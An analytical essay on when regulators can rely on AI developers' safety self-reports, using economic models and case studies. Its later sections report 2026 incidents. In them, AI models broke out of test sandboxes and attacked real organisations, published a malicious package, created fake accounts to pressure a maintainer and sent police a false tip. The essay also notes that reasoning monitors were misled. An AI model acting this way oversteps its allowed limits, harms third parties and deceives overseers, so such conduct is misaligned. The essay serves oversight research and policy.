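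Neither the experiments nor the nursing-home studies show how large this loss would be, because neither measured whether people volunteer bad news. The experiments measured effort in a game, and the nursing-home studies measured compliance with care standards.

### Whether "trust but verify" makes sense

Taken literally, the slogan "trust but verify" can sound like advice to rely on someone's word and also act as if you don't. An official who accepts a developer's report that a model is safe, but has the model tested because the developer may be lying, doesn't trust the developer's word in Keren's sense or in Faulkner's affective sense. She may still have predictive trust. She can think the report is probably true and act on it for now, but order the test because the risk is too large to rely on a report that is only probably true.

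The slogan is easier to defend if the trust and the verification concern different things. Under California's narrower maxim, officials trust expertise and verify claims. They can let developers, who know their models best, design the tests, and have someone else check the reported results. This is consistent, although designing the tests gives a developer some influence over the results. Verification is also compatible with trust if it is routine. An official who trusts a developer completely can still audit it if the law requires audits of every company, just as a shop owner can count every cashier's till, including her oldest friend's.

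Alternatively, officials who use the slogan may only act as if they trusted developers. In *As if trust*, MacKenzie and Moore (2024) argue that people sometimes choose to do this without enough reason to trust, or even with good reasons for distrust, because they think the extra risk may be worth taking. This describes a regulator that lets companies write their own safety frameworks because it has no staff who could write them. Such a regulator needs verification more than one whose trust rests on good evidence, and checking won't damage its trust in the company, because it has none. But a company may be less frank if it discovers that officials were only acting as if they trusted it.

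"Trust but verify" therefore makes sense as a way to divide up work, but it is misleading if it suggests that an agency can trust a developer's answer to a question and still treat that question as open. Dividing the work between different people may also help. Jones observed that trust makes us interpret others' actions more favourably, so they can fool us. An official who talks regularly with a company's engineers may come to read a gap in a report as an oversight, while an auditor who has never met them will ask what is missing. An agency could leave the testing to auditors and have a different official take engineers' calls about worries that no form covers. That official could offer a fair hearing but not complete secrecy, because the agency would still have to act if it learned of a grave danger in confidence.

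## When a self-report can be believed without trust

The fourth step of the argument for monitoring is that relying on a party with a stake in the answer is justified only if someone checks its reports. Economists have studied for decades when to believe an interested party, mostly without using the idea of trust. They assume that a company will say whatever is most profitable, and ask when that is the truth. When it is, an official can believe a developer's report even if she thinks its managers would willingly lie to her.

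### When disclosure pays

Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If the company tells the regulator, it will have to delay the release and pay for better safeguards. Call the total cost of disclosure c. If the company keeps quiet, it risks a penalty F, but it pays this only if someone finds out, and the chance of that is p. A developer that cares only about money will disclose the result only if

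c ≤ pF.

A hypothetical example shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose disclosure would cost a company $200 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so even a company that was certain to get caught would save $199 million by keeping quiet. The European maximum is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. That company does better to disclose if p, its chance of getting caught, is more than one third.

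A one-third chance of detecting a fact is high when the fact may exist only in a few files on the company's own computers. Someone has to look in the right place and then recognise the problem. If inspectors examine half of all models and spot the danger in 40% of those they examine, p is only 20%, and the penalty would have to be $1 billion.

A company that hides a danger may lose customers and investors as well as pay a fine. If discovery would cost the developer $999 million in lost business on top of a $1 million fine, a 20% chance of discovery is enough. This depends on somebody telling the customers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which journalists observe developers' safety practices and inform users, who then decide whether to adopt the product. But publicity about an honest admission can also drive customers away,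 which raises c. Reputation therefore helps only if the public punishes companies that get caught more than companies that admit the danger themselves.

Legal liability can also either encourage or discourage honest reporting. A company may have to pay victims more if it hid a danger, but writing the danger down may give them evidence of its negligence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that fear of creating such evidence leads to investigators' findings being buried, and that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer hiring lawyers to hiring safety engineers.

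A developer can also avoid having to disclose problems by not looking for them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. The condition c ≤ pF covers only what a developer already knows, so a penalty for hiding test results may lead developers to run fewer tests.

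### Lighter penalties for companies that confess

Regulators can also encourage disclosure by reducing penalties for those who come forward. Hit-and-run laws work similarly, by punishing drivers who fail to report an accident. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyzes when this is a good policy. In its basic model, inspectors examine people at random with probability p and make offenders pay a penalty s. Offenders who confess pay a smaller penalty r and are not examined, so they will confess if r ≤ ps.

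Suppose the penalty is $600 million and inspectors examine a third of the companies that don't confess. If the law charges companies that confess $200 million, an offender expects to lose the same amount whether or not it confesses. Breaking the law is no more attractive than before, but the inspectors have less to do. With 300 companies, 60 of them offenders, they would have to examine 100 if none confessed. Once the 60 have confessed, they examine a third of the other 240, which is 80.

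The model leaves out the other costs of confessing. A developer that also loses $200 million by delaying its release will confess only if c + r ≤ ps. With the same figures, the regulator could not impose any penalty and still expect a confession. If the chance of detection rose to a half, it could impose a penalty of up to $100 million.

This is a reason not to punish some reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) offers a scheme in European aviation law as a possible model for AI. The scheme combines compulsory and voluntary reporting of safety incidents, protects the people who report them from punishment, and requires identifying details to be removed. Confidentiality can greatly reduce the cost of disclosure. If it cut the developer's cost from $200 million to $20 million, a one-in-thirty chance of a $600 million penalty would be enough to deter concealment.

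Leniency cannot replace inspection, however. If regulators never inspect anyone, offenders have nothing to gain by confessing. Kaplow and Shavell prove that the best self-reporting scheme always includes some inspections, even when they are so expensive that it would be best to have none without self-reporting. Their basic model also assumes that inspections always uncover the truth, but tests of frontier AI models do not always do so.

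In this model, inspectors don't need to check people who confess, because innocent people have no reason to confess. A regulator can likewise believe, without checking, most developers that report a danger in their own models, because the admission costs them money. This is an exception to the fourth step of the argument. The regulator should still ask whether the developer might gain from the bad news, since a developer could exaggerate its model's hacking skills to impress investors.

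### How far a report should change an official's mind

Good news from a developer is harder to evaluate, but even an unchecked report can carry some information. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much. Suppose an official thinks that 10% of new models are dangerous. Developers report 99% of safe models as safe, but they also report 60% of dangerous models as safe, either because they are lying or because their tests missed the danger. These figures are invented too. After a report that a model is safe, the probability that it is dangerous is

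(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 6.3%.

If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and developers report 891 safe models and 60 dangerous ones as safe, then about 6.3% of the 951 models reported safe are dangerous. The official started with a 10% chance of danger, so the reports have reassured her only a little.

Now suppose independent checks reduce the share of dangerous models reported as safe from 60% to 10%. Then only 10 of the 901 models reported as safe are dangerous, or about 1.1%.

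The table adds a case in which every developer is honest but their tests still miss 30% of the dangerous models.

| | Dangerous models reported as safe | Chance of danger after a "safe" report | Chance of danger after a "dangerous" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60% | 6.3% | 82% |
| Honest developers, imperfect tests | 30% | 3.3% | 89% |
| Independent checks | 10% | 1.1% | 91% |

Penalties for lying can at best move the official from the first row to the second, because they do nothing about dangers that the developer hasn't found. Reports of danger need less checking because, as the last column shows, four out of five models that developers call dangerous really are, even without checks.

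A 6.3% chance of danger may be acceptable when the official is choosing which company to inspect this month, but it is far too high when she is deciding whether to permit the release of a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strict about small decisions, for which an unchecked report may be enough.

She would still need to know roughly how often developers report dangerous models as safe. The 60% in the example is an assumption, and in practice she could estimate it only by checking some reports and seeing how many were wrong. Without the results of such checks, she has no good way to decide how much weight to give an unchecked report.

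### What silence can reveal

Officials may also be able to learn from what a developer leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that companies have a strong incentive to reveal the quality of their products, because sensible customers assume the worst about a company that says nothing. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) calls the result "unraveling".

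Suppose five developers have each tested a model and given it a different danger score, from 1 for the safest to 5 for the most dangerous. They may keep the score to themselves, but they can't lie about it. An official who hears nothing will assume that a model has the average score, which is 3. The developers with scores of 1 and 2 don't want her to think that, so they publish. She now knows that the silent developers have scores of 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 4, so the developer with a 3 publishes to show that its model is safer than that. The average of the remaining two is 4.5, so the developer with a 4 publishes as well. Only one developer is still silent, and the official can infer that its score is 5.

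This doesn't work if the official can't tell whether a silent developer has anything to hide. Suppose there are also five developers that have never tested their models, and whose scores would also average 3 if they had. The developers with scores of 1, 2 and 3 still publish. But the silent group is now these five plus the two with scores of 4 and 5, and its average is about 3.4, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 both look better if they say nothing.

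Frontier developers are in a good position to hide in this way, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run. Testing is also expensive, so it is plausible that a company hasn't done it. If a regulator required every developer to run a particular test, silence about the result would be suspicious. But the regulator would still have to check that the company had run the test properly.

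The argument also holds only if officials are suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could disclose private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the uninformed players were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what it had concealed. Similarly, most restaurants don't display their hygiene grades unless the law makes them. Regulators of frontier AI may get very little feedback, because they may never learn what a silent developer knew.

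Even where unravelling works, it assumes that developers cannot lie about their scores. Officials can draw conclusions from a developer's silence without an inspection, but they need some way to verify the scores that other developers report.

### Who will pay for checking

Checks cost money, and two recent models address whether anyone will keep paying for them. Both use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies that earn others the most. The payoffs in their equations and computer simulations are invented, so the results follow from the models' assumptions and aren't evidence of how real companies behave.

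*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers who decide whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to pay to enforce the rules. In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, even without enforcing the rules. Enforcement only costs them money, so they give it up. Developers then stop paying for safety because nobody imposes the official penalties, however severe they are.

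The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. This produced some enforcement but could lead to a cycle. Once enforcement had made developers safe, regulators had nobody left to catch and stopped looking, and unsafe developers returned. The second was to let users refuse to adopt AI if the regulator had a bad reputation, so that regulators had to enforce the rules to get their funding. Developers became safe when enforcement cost 0.5 units, but generally not when it cost 5, because the regulator's funding was worth only 4 units and it would have lost money by enforcing the rules.

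These regulators behave more like private auditors competing for business than like a government office with a fixed budget. The result is still relevant to the fourth step of the argument, because an official who relies on a checked report also relies on the checker, who needs a reason to do the job well.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as reduced monitoring. Users in its model deal with the same developer for ten rounds and can pay to check whether its product is safe. A trusting user checks every round until she has seen three safe rounds in a row. After that she checks only a quarter of the time, but returns to checking every round if she finds the product unsafe. On this definition, trust comes in degrees and someone who trusts can still monitor, whereas Keren thinks trust rules out precautions.

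Occasional checks matter because the threat of losing a user can deter a developer from being unsafe when the penalty is too small to do so. In the main simulations, a developer earns 4 units in each round that a user adopts its product. Safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe product is only 0.1. If the user never checks, the developer earns 3.5 a round by being safe and 3.9 by being unsafe. If the user checks and leaves after the first unsafe round, the unsafe developer earns 3.9 once and nothing afterwards, an average of 0.39 over the ten rounds.

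When checks were cheap, developers in these simulations became safe. When a check cost 0.5 units, they swung between safe and unsafe behaviour. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and users then abandoned the technology. When the simulated players learned by trial and error instead of copying others, they coped better with expensive checks, but developers still became unsafe at a cost of 2. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI requires both affordable checks and penalties larger than the cost of safety.

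In this model, users do all the monitoring, and the regulator is represented only by the size of the penalty. A user who checks always learns the truth and can walk away if she doesn't like what she finds. An agency that can't block an AI model's release has no such option, so it would depend more heavily on penalties.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best field evidence on whether checks make reports more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories that could cause a lot of pollution to submit yearly reports by outside auditors. These reports are close to self-reports because the factories choose and pay the auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to report what the factories want.

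In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. About half of the factories, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid the more accurate auditors a higher fee.

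Under the old system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported only 7% of factories over the limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the engineers'. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take them all.

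The regulator could bar dishonest auditors from working, and it could close a factory or cut off its electricity. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected about a tenth of these factories from water or power. But it thought the audits too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them, so in terms of the disclosure condition, F was large but p was close to zero.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut it the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

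The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from the repeat visits and how much from the new way of choosing and paying auditors. The visits also had an advantage that checks on AI models lack. An engineer could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, usually within a couple of weeks, and anyone could compare the two numbers.

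### German banks' estimates of their own risks

Banking is a closer parallel to frontier AI, because regulators let large banks measure their risks with their own models. A bank must finance part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under rules introduced in 2007, German banks could choose to have this requirement based on their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

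Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 banks, of which 45 took up this option. Supervisors had to approve the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not yet for others. The researchers looked for companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan of each kind. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default in the next year, but the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined the capital requirement.

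These loans were no safer. If the rules had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for them, an increase of 76%. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the risk. The banks that were shortest of capital, and so had the most to gain, tended to report the lowest risks.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. The estimate for an existing loan did not change significantly when it came under the new rules, and the problem was worse for loans made after the reform. A large bank might have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and it could arrive at a low estimate through many individually defensible choices. A penalty for false statements would do little to prevent this, because there may be no particular statement that anyone can prove false.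 A developer that decides how to test its own model has similar freedom.

The study also suggests that checking may not be enough. Supervisors had examined the banks' models before approving them, and the banks had to validate them every year, but the bias was still there at the end of the study in 2012. Researchers found it by comparing the estimates with what happened to thousands of loans. Regulators of frontier AI can't make that comparison for catastrophes, which they hope will never happen, so they would have to test developers' claims in some other way.

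But the same banks also provide some of the best evidence that self-reports can be accurate. Where their estimates did not yet affect the capital requirement, the estimates closely matched the actual default rate in 2008 and were slightly too pessimistic over the next four years. The banks evidently measured risk well when they had nothing to gain from a low number. Supervision may still have kept them careful, since they needed good estimates to get their models approved.

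Independent credit ratings also seem to have reduced the bias, which was smaller for the few borrowers that had them. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were reluctant to understate risks when supervisors could check the banks' estimates against another figure.

### Boeing and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of American aircraft manufacturers act on its behalf, so Boeing could certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX. The manufacturers still pay these employees, so they have a conflict of interest like that of the auditors in Gujarat. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX planes crashed after faulty sensor readings caused flight-control software called MCAS to push their noses down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

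In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. The two had learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA believed, but did not tell the group. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him. Boeing had a clear motive to keep the training requirements light, since airlines prefer planes their pilots can fly without expensive new training.

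These two pilots were not the employees who certified the plane for the FAA, so their conduct was a failure of ordinary self-reporting that occurred alongside delegation. The case also involved an honest error by Boeing's engineers, who had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation of MCAS. A penalty for lying would not have corrected that assumption, but independent engineers who questioned it might have.

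Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. A penalty that large might well have made disclosure cheaper than deception if the company had expected to get caught. But the deception came to light only because the planes crashed. A chance of detection that comes mostly from the catastrophe itself is of very little use to a regulator of catastrophic risks, even if it is high enough to satisfy the formula.

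### How goodwill changes the sum

A company with a stake in what it reports may still have good reason to tell the truth. An airline wants to know about a faulty part as much as the regulator does, because it doesn't want to lose its planes. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that systems for reporting incidents may work better where those who report share an interest in exposing the problem, or where the law protects them from the consequences. A frontier developer might readily report an attempt to steal its model, since it wants the thieves caught, but it has less reason to report that its own safeguards don't work.

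The fourth step of the argument should therefore be narrower. When a mistake would be serious, officials should not act on reassuring news from a company that profits by giving it, unless a false report would probably be discovered in time. Officials don't have to check every report to make discovery likely. In Gujarat, for example, the engineers repeated only one reading in five.

Trust can reduce the amount of checking further, at least in principle. Suppose the developer in the first example also cares about honesty, or about the good opinion of officials who rely on it, and would give up $100 million rather than deceive them. Call this amount H. The developer now discloses its test result if

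c ≤ pF + H.

With a disclosure cost of $200 million and a penalty of $600 million, the necessary chance of detection falls from one third to one sixth. A regulator could gain no more than this from Pettit's kind of trust, and would have to know that H was real. Every developer has a reason to claim that it cares about honesty, and the regulator can't look up H.

The same calculation also shows how the opposing view could be right about some checks. Suppose the regulator raises the chance of detection from one sixth to one quarter, and the developer resents this so much that H falls from $100 million to $40 million. The right-hand side of the condition drops from $200 million to $190 million, and a developer that would have disclosed the danger now hides it. If the chance of detection were one third, the developer would disclose even with no goodwill left.

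## How accurate frontier developers' self-reports have been

An official deciding how much weight to give a developer's safety report needs to know how often such reports are wrong. The earlier example assumed that developers report 60% of dangerous models as safe, but that figure was made up, and nobody knows the real one. The evidence consists of studies of how much companies disclose and a handful of cases, mostly from 2026, in which someone could compare a company's account with other information.

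### Why accuracy is hard to measure

People find errors in developers' self-reports mainly where they have checked. Most of the known errors are Anthropic's, partly because it publishes long risk reports and invites reviewers. A company that publishes almost nothing gives reviewers little to check, so ranking companies by their known errors would reward the secretive ones.

Companies have also had a say in what reviewers publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, previously had to submit some of its evaluation reports to companies for approval, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The public can't tell whether this kept any unfavourable findings from being published. The 2026 report did not need the companies' approval, but METR says it did not design the project to provide robust accountability.

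Some claims are hard to check even with full access. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 when the true chance is one in 100. A year without a catastrophe is 99.99% likely if the developer is right and 99% likely if it is wrong, so observing such a year is almost no evidence either way.

A company that makes a statement it knows is untrue deserves punishment, but one that believes a wrong statement after a reasonable effort to check it has made an honest error. A company can also mislead people by leaving out something they would have wanted to know. Outsiders can sometimes prove that a statement was wrong, but they can rarely see what its writers knew at the time.

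### Scores for disclosure

In 2023 several companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public information to score companies on a rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all scored at least 60%.

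A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. Many of the promises were vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor them, so what the companies had done was still highly uncertain two years later. A company could score badly if it guarded its models well but didn't say how, or score well by describing a safeguard it hardly used.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the source of the California Report's low openness scores, has the same limitation. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The three most open companies all sell mainly to businesses. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the exact middle. The researchers take this as a sign that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one.

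Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked closely with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures effort. It gives credit for publishing information without testing whether the information is true. The fall in scores in 2025 means that outsiders have less to check, but the statements companies still publish could be as accurate as before. Ratings of companies' safety practices based only on published documents can't show whether those statements are accurate either.

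### Damaging incidents that companies disclosed

The best evidence in the developers' favour is that they have reported their own serious failures. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days later, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious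 software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. None of the three organisations had detected the intrusions.

Anthropic could probably have kept these incidents quiet for some time. It also had reason to, since both companies were planning to sell shares to the public, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests* notes. In terms of the disclosure condition, the cost c was high and the chance of detection p seems to have been low, so something else must have favoured disclosure. Anthropic may have cared about honesty or the victims, or calculated that owning up would look better in the long run.

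But Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement, about three months after the earliest of the three incidents. Replying to a letter from Anthropic, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar 2026).

Anthropic has also volunteered facts that an inspector might not have asked about. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that more than 10% of the environments in which Anthropic was training its models had needed repairs, and that some of its reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings about faulty environments. Anthropic had also accidentally trained on some of the models' written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because doing so could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

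In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revealed a lot that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. This improved his opinion of Anthropic, provided that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of an unchecked report have to assume that the developer has not left out the worst, however frank the report seems.

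### Corrections to Anthropic's first account

Anthropic later corrected two things in its July account, the first being the number of incidents. The company had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed some tests that had internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, and through them discovered a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. It then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that this review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

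The original count looks like an honest error. Anthropic had said how many runs it searched, though not exactly what they covered, and it published the correction itself. But it might have taken longer to find the missing transcripts if an outsider had not been about to look at them.

The second correction concerned the cause. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). It argued that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The models had mostly written this in their reasoning as they worked.

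The company's researchers then tested that explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from different points in the transcript and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the transcript, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and that the model had been reckless. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

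So Anthropic had taken an unverified account of its model at face value, the same mistake a regulator can make about a company. Automated monitors can make this mistake too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify it as a simulation.

This failure differed from hiding evidence, because the July post already included facts that a careful reader could have used to question Anthropic's conclusion. In it, Anthropic reported that another model, Claude Opus 4.7, kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, and that Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack. Still, the company had first settled on the explanation least damaging to its product. The German banks that underestimated their own risks show that this can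 happen without anyone lying.

### The letter to Congress

On August 10, Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents, including the logs. Anthropic replied on August 24. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected to the reply's claim that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin says, in a list of criticisms reproduced by Mowshowitz, that Anthropic later walked this claim back.

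Anthropic's public statements did change quickly. On August 31, a week after the letter, Anthropic wrote that the incidents reflected two alignment problems as well as poor operational security, and in September it described those problems as serious. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin at length. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better and took responsibility for it, but argued that the company's costly decisions for safety far outweighed its mistakes.

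The disputed line was misleading, because a member of Congress who read it would probably have concluded that Anthropic only needed to close an internet connection. But it was not plainly false. Even in September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the tasks it had given them, and a model can behave recklessly without having a goal of its own. The public evidence doesn't show whether the people who wrote the line knew what the company's researchers would publish a week later.

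Casar complained that Anthropic's letter had left out how often models it used internally had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three known incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic announced the fourth. It had found the missing transcripts sometime in August, so it is unclear whether it knew about that incident when it wrote to Congress.

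Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance to Congress that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents, which nobody outside the company could test without the logs. Anthropic's later tests partly supported the assurance, though the company ran them itself. The filters on one released model would have blocked all three original incidents, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. Casar was also dissatisfied with OpenAI, which had withheld its logs too, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

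Anthropic was more open in a post it chose to publish than in its letter to politicians who had accused it of possible negligence. This could support the view that suspicion makes developers less candid. But Congress might have acted on the letter, so Anthropic also had more to gain from being reassuring in it. Either explanation is a problem for officials who hope to learn about risks just by asking.

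### The British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran its own test of Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards and deliberately gave the model internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported the incident on August 4 and says no harm resulted.

The institute later replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often said they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave otherwise.

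Anthropic's account of this incident was no milder. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the conduct of the company's model "a severe form of dishonesty". A company trying to protect its product would be unlikely to use those words, but by then Anthropic could not have denied what the institute had seen.

The British test also weakens the explanation in Anthropic's letter, because the model attacked a real target there too, even though no misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The institute had announced this almost three weeks before Anthropic wrote to Congress. A model may do similar things for different reasons in different tests, but the announcement should have made Anthropic more cautious about blaming the setup.

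### METR's reviews of risk reports

Anthropic has also let METR review several of the reports in which it argues that the risks from its models are low. The results have been mixed:

- Anthropic argued in 2025 that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied drafts without redactions, and METR agreed with its assessment.
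- A later report made the case for Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places.
- Anthropic also argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and it repeated that verdict in an updated review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

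The last verdict is the harshest, but it is about the argument, and the conclusion may still be right. According to Mowshowitz's later summary, METR doubted the method in one of the company's risk reports but was satisfied that the risk was low.

METR's approval also has limits, because its reviewers worked largely from documents that Anthropic gave them. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion and whether the redactions hid anything important, but they would have had trouble noticing a test result that Anthropic had left out of every document. In the British test, by contrast, the institute ran the model itself and kept its own records.

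### Late and missing reports

OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and other websites, and the company chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in weeks earlier, so a company's disclosure of one incident is weak evidence that it will disclose others.

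A company can also fail to report something because the people who noticed it did not pass it on. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that an internal team had seen unauthorised communication by the models as early as late May, as Casar noted in his letter to Anthropic. Nobody escalated it. If OpenAI had assured a regulator in June that it knew of no such behaviour, its executives might have believed this even though some of their staff had evidence against it.

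Other reports have arrived late. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused outside websites, including some run by American government agencies. In July, one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the police the same week it reported them publicly. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Most of the delay was in detection, which a stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened. On the same day as Anthropic's disclosure, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring companies to notify those affected by such incidents.

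Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, told Reuters he suspected that several leading companies had experienced other incidents that they had not detected or disclosed. Self-reports that no one has checked can't confirm or refute this.

The known cases can be sorted roughly as follows:

| Case | Kind | What led to the disclosure or correction |
|---|---|---|
| The companies' July reports of break-ins | Accurate on the central facts | OpenAI's own decision, which then prompted Anthropic to search |
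| Anthropic's count of three incidents | Honest error | Preparations for METR's investigation |
| Anthropic's claim about what its models believed | Probably an honest error | Anthropic's own experiments |
| The explanation in the letter to Congress | Misleading, but not shown to be a deliberate falsehood | Anthropic's later posts |
| Questions the letter did not answer | Omission | Casar's reply |
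| The takeover of the wiki | Omission | Reuters |
| The false tip to the police | Accurate but late | Anthropic's own review |
| The claim of very low risk from automated research | Unresolved | METR's review |

None of these cases is a proven lie. That is only weak evidence that developers rarely lie, because a company would try hardest to hide a lie. But it does affect what a regulator should spend money on, since penalties for deliberate falsehood would have done little about the missed transcripts or the mistaken explanation. In five of the eight cases, somebody outside the company exposed a gap or gave the company a reason to look again.

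### Staff who can talk to outsiders

A company's own researchers are often the first to know that one of its reports is wrong, and outsiders may depend on them to learn of the error. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

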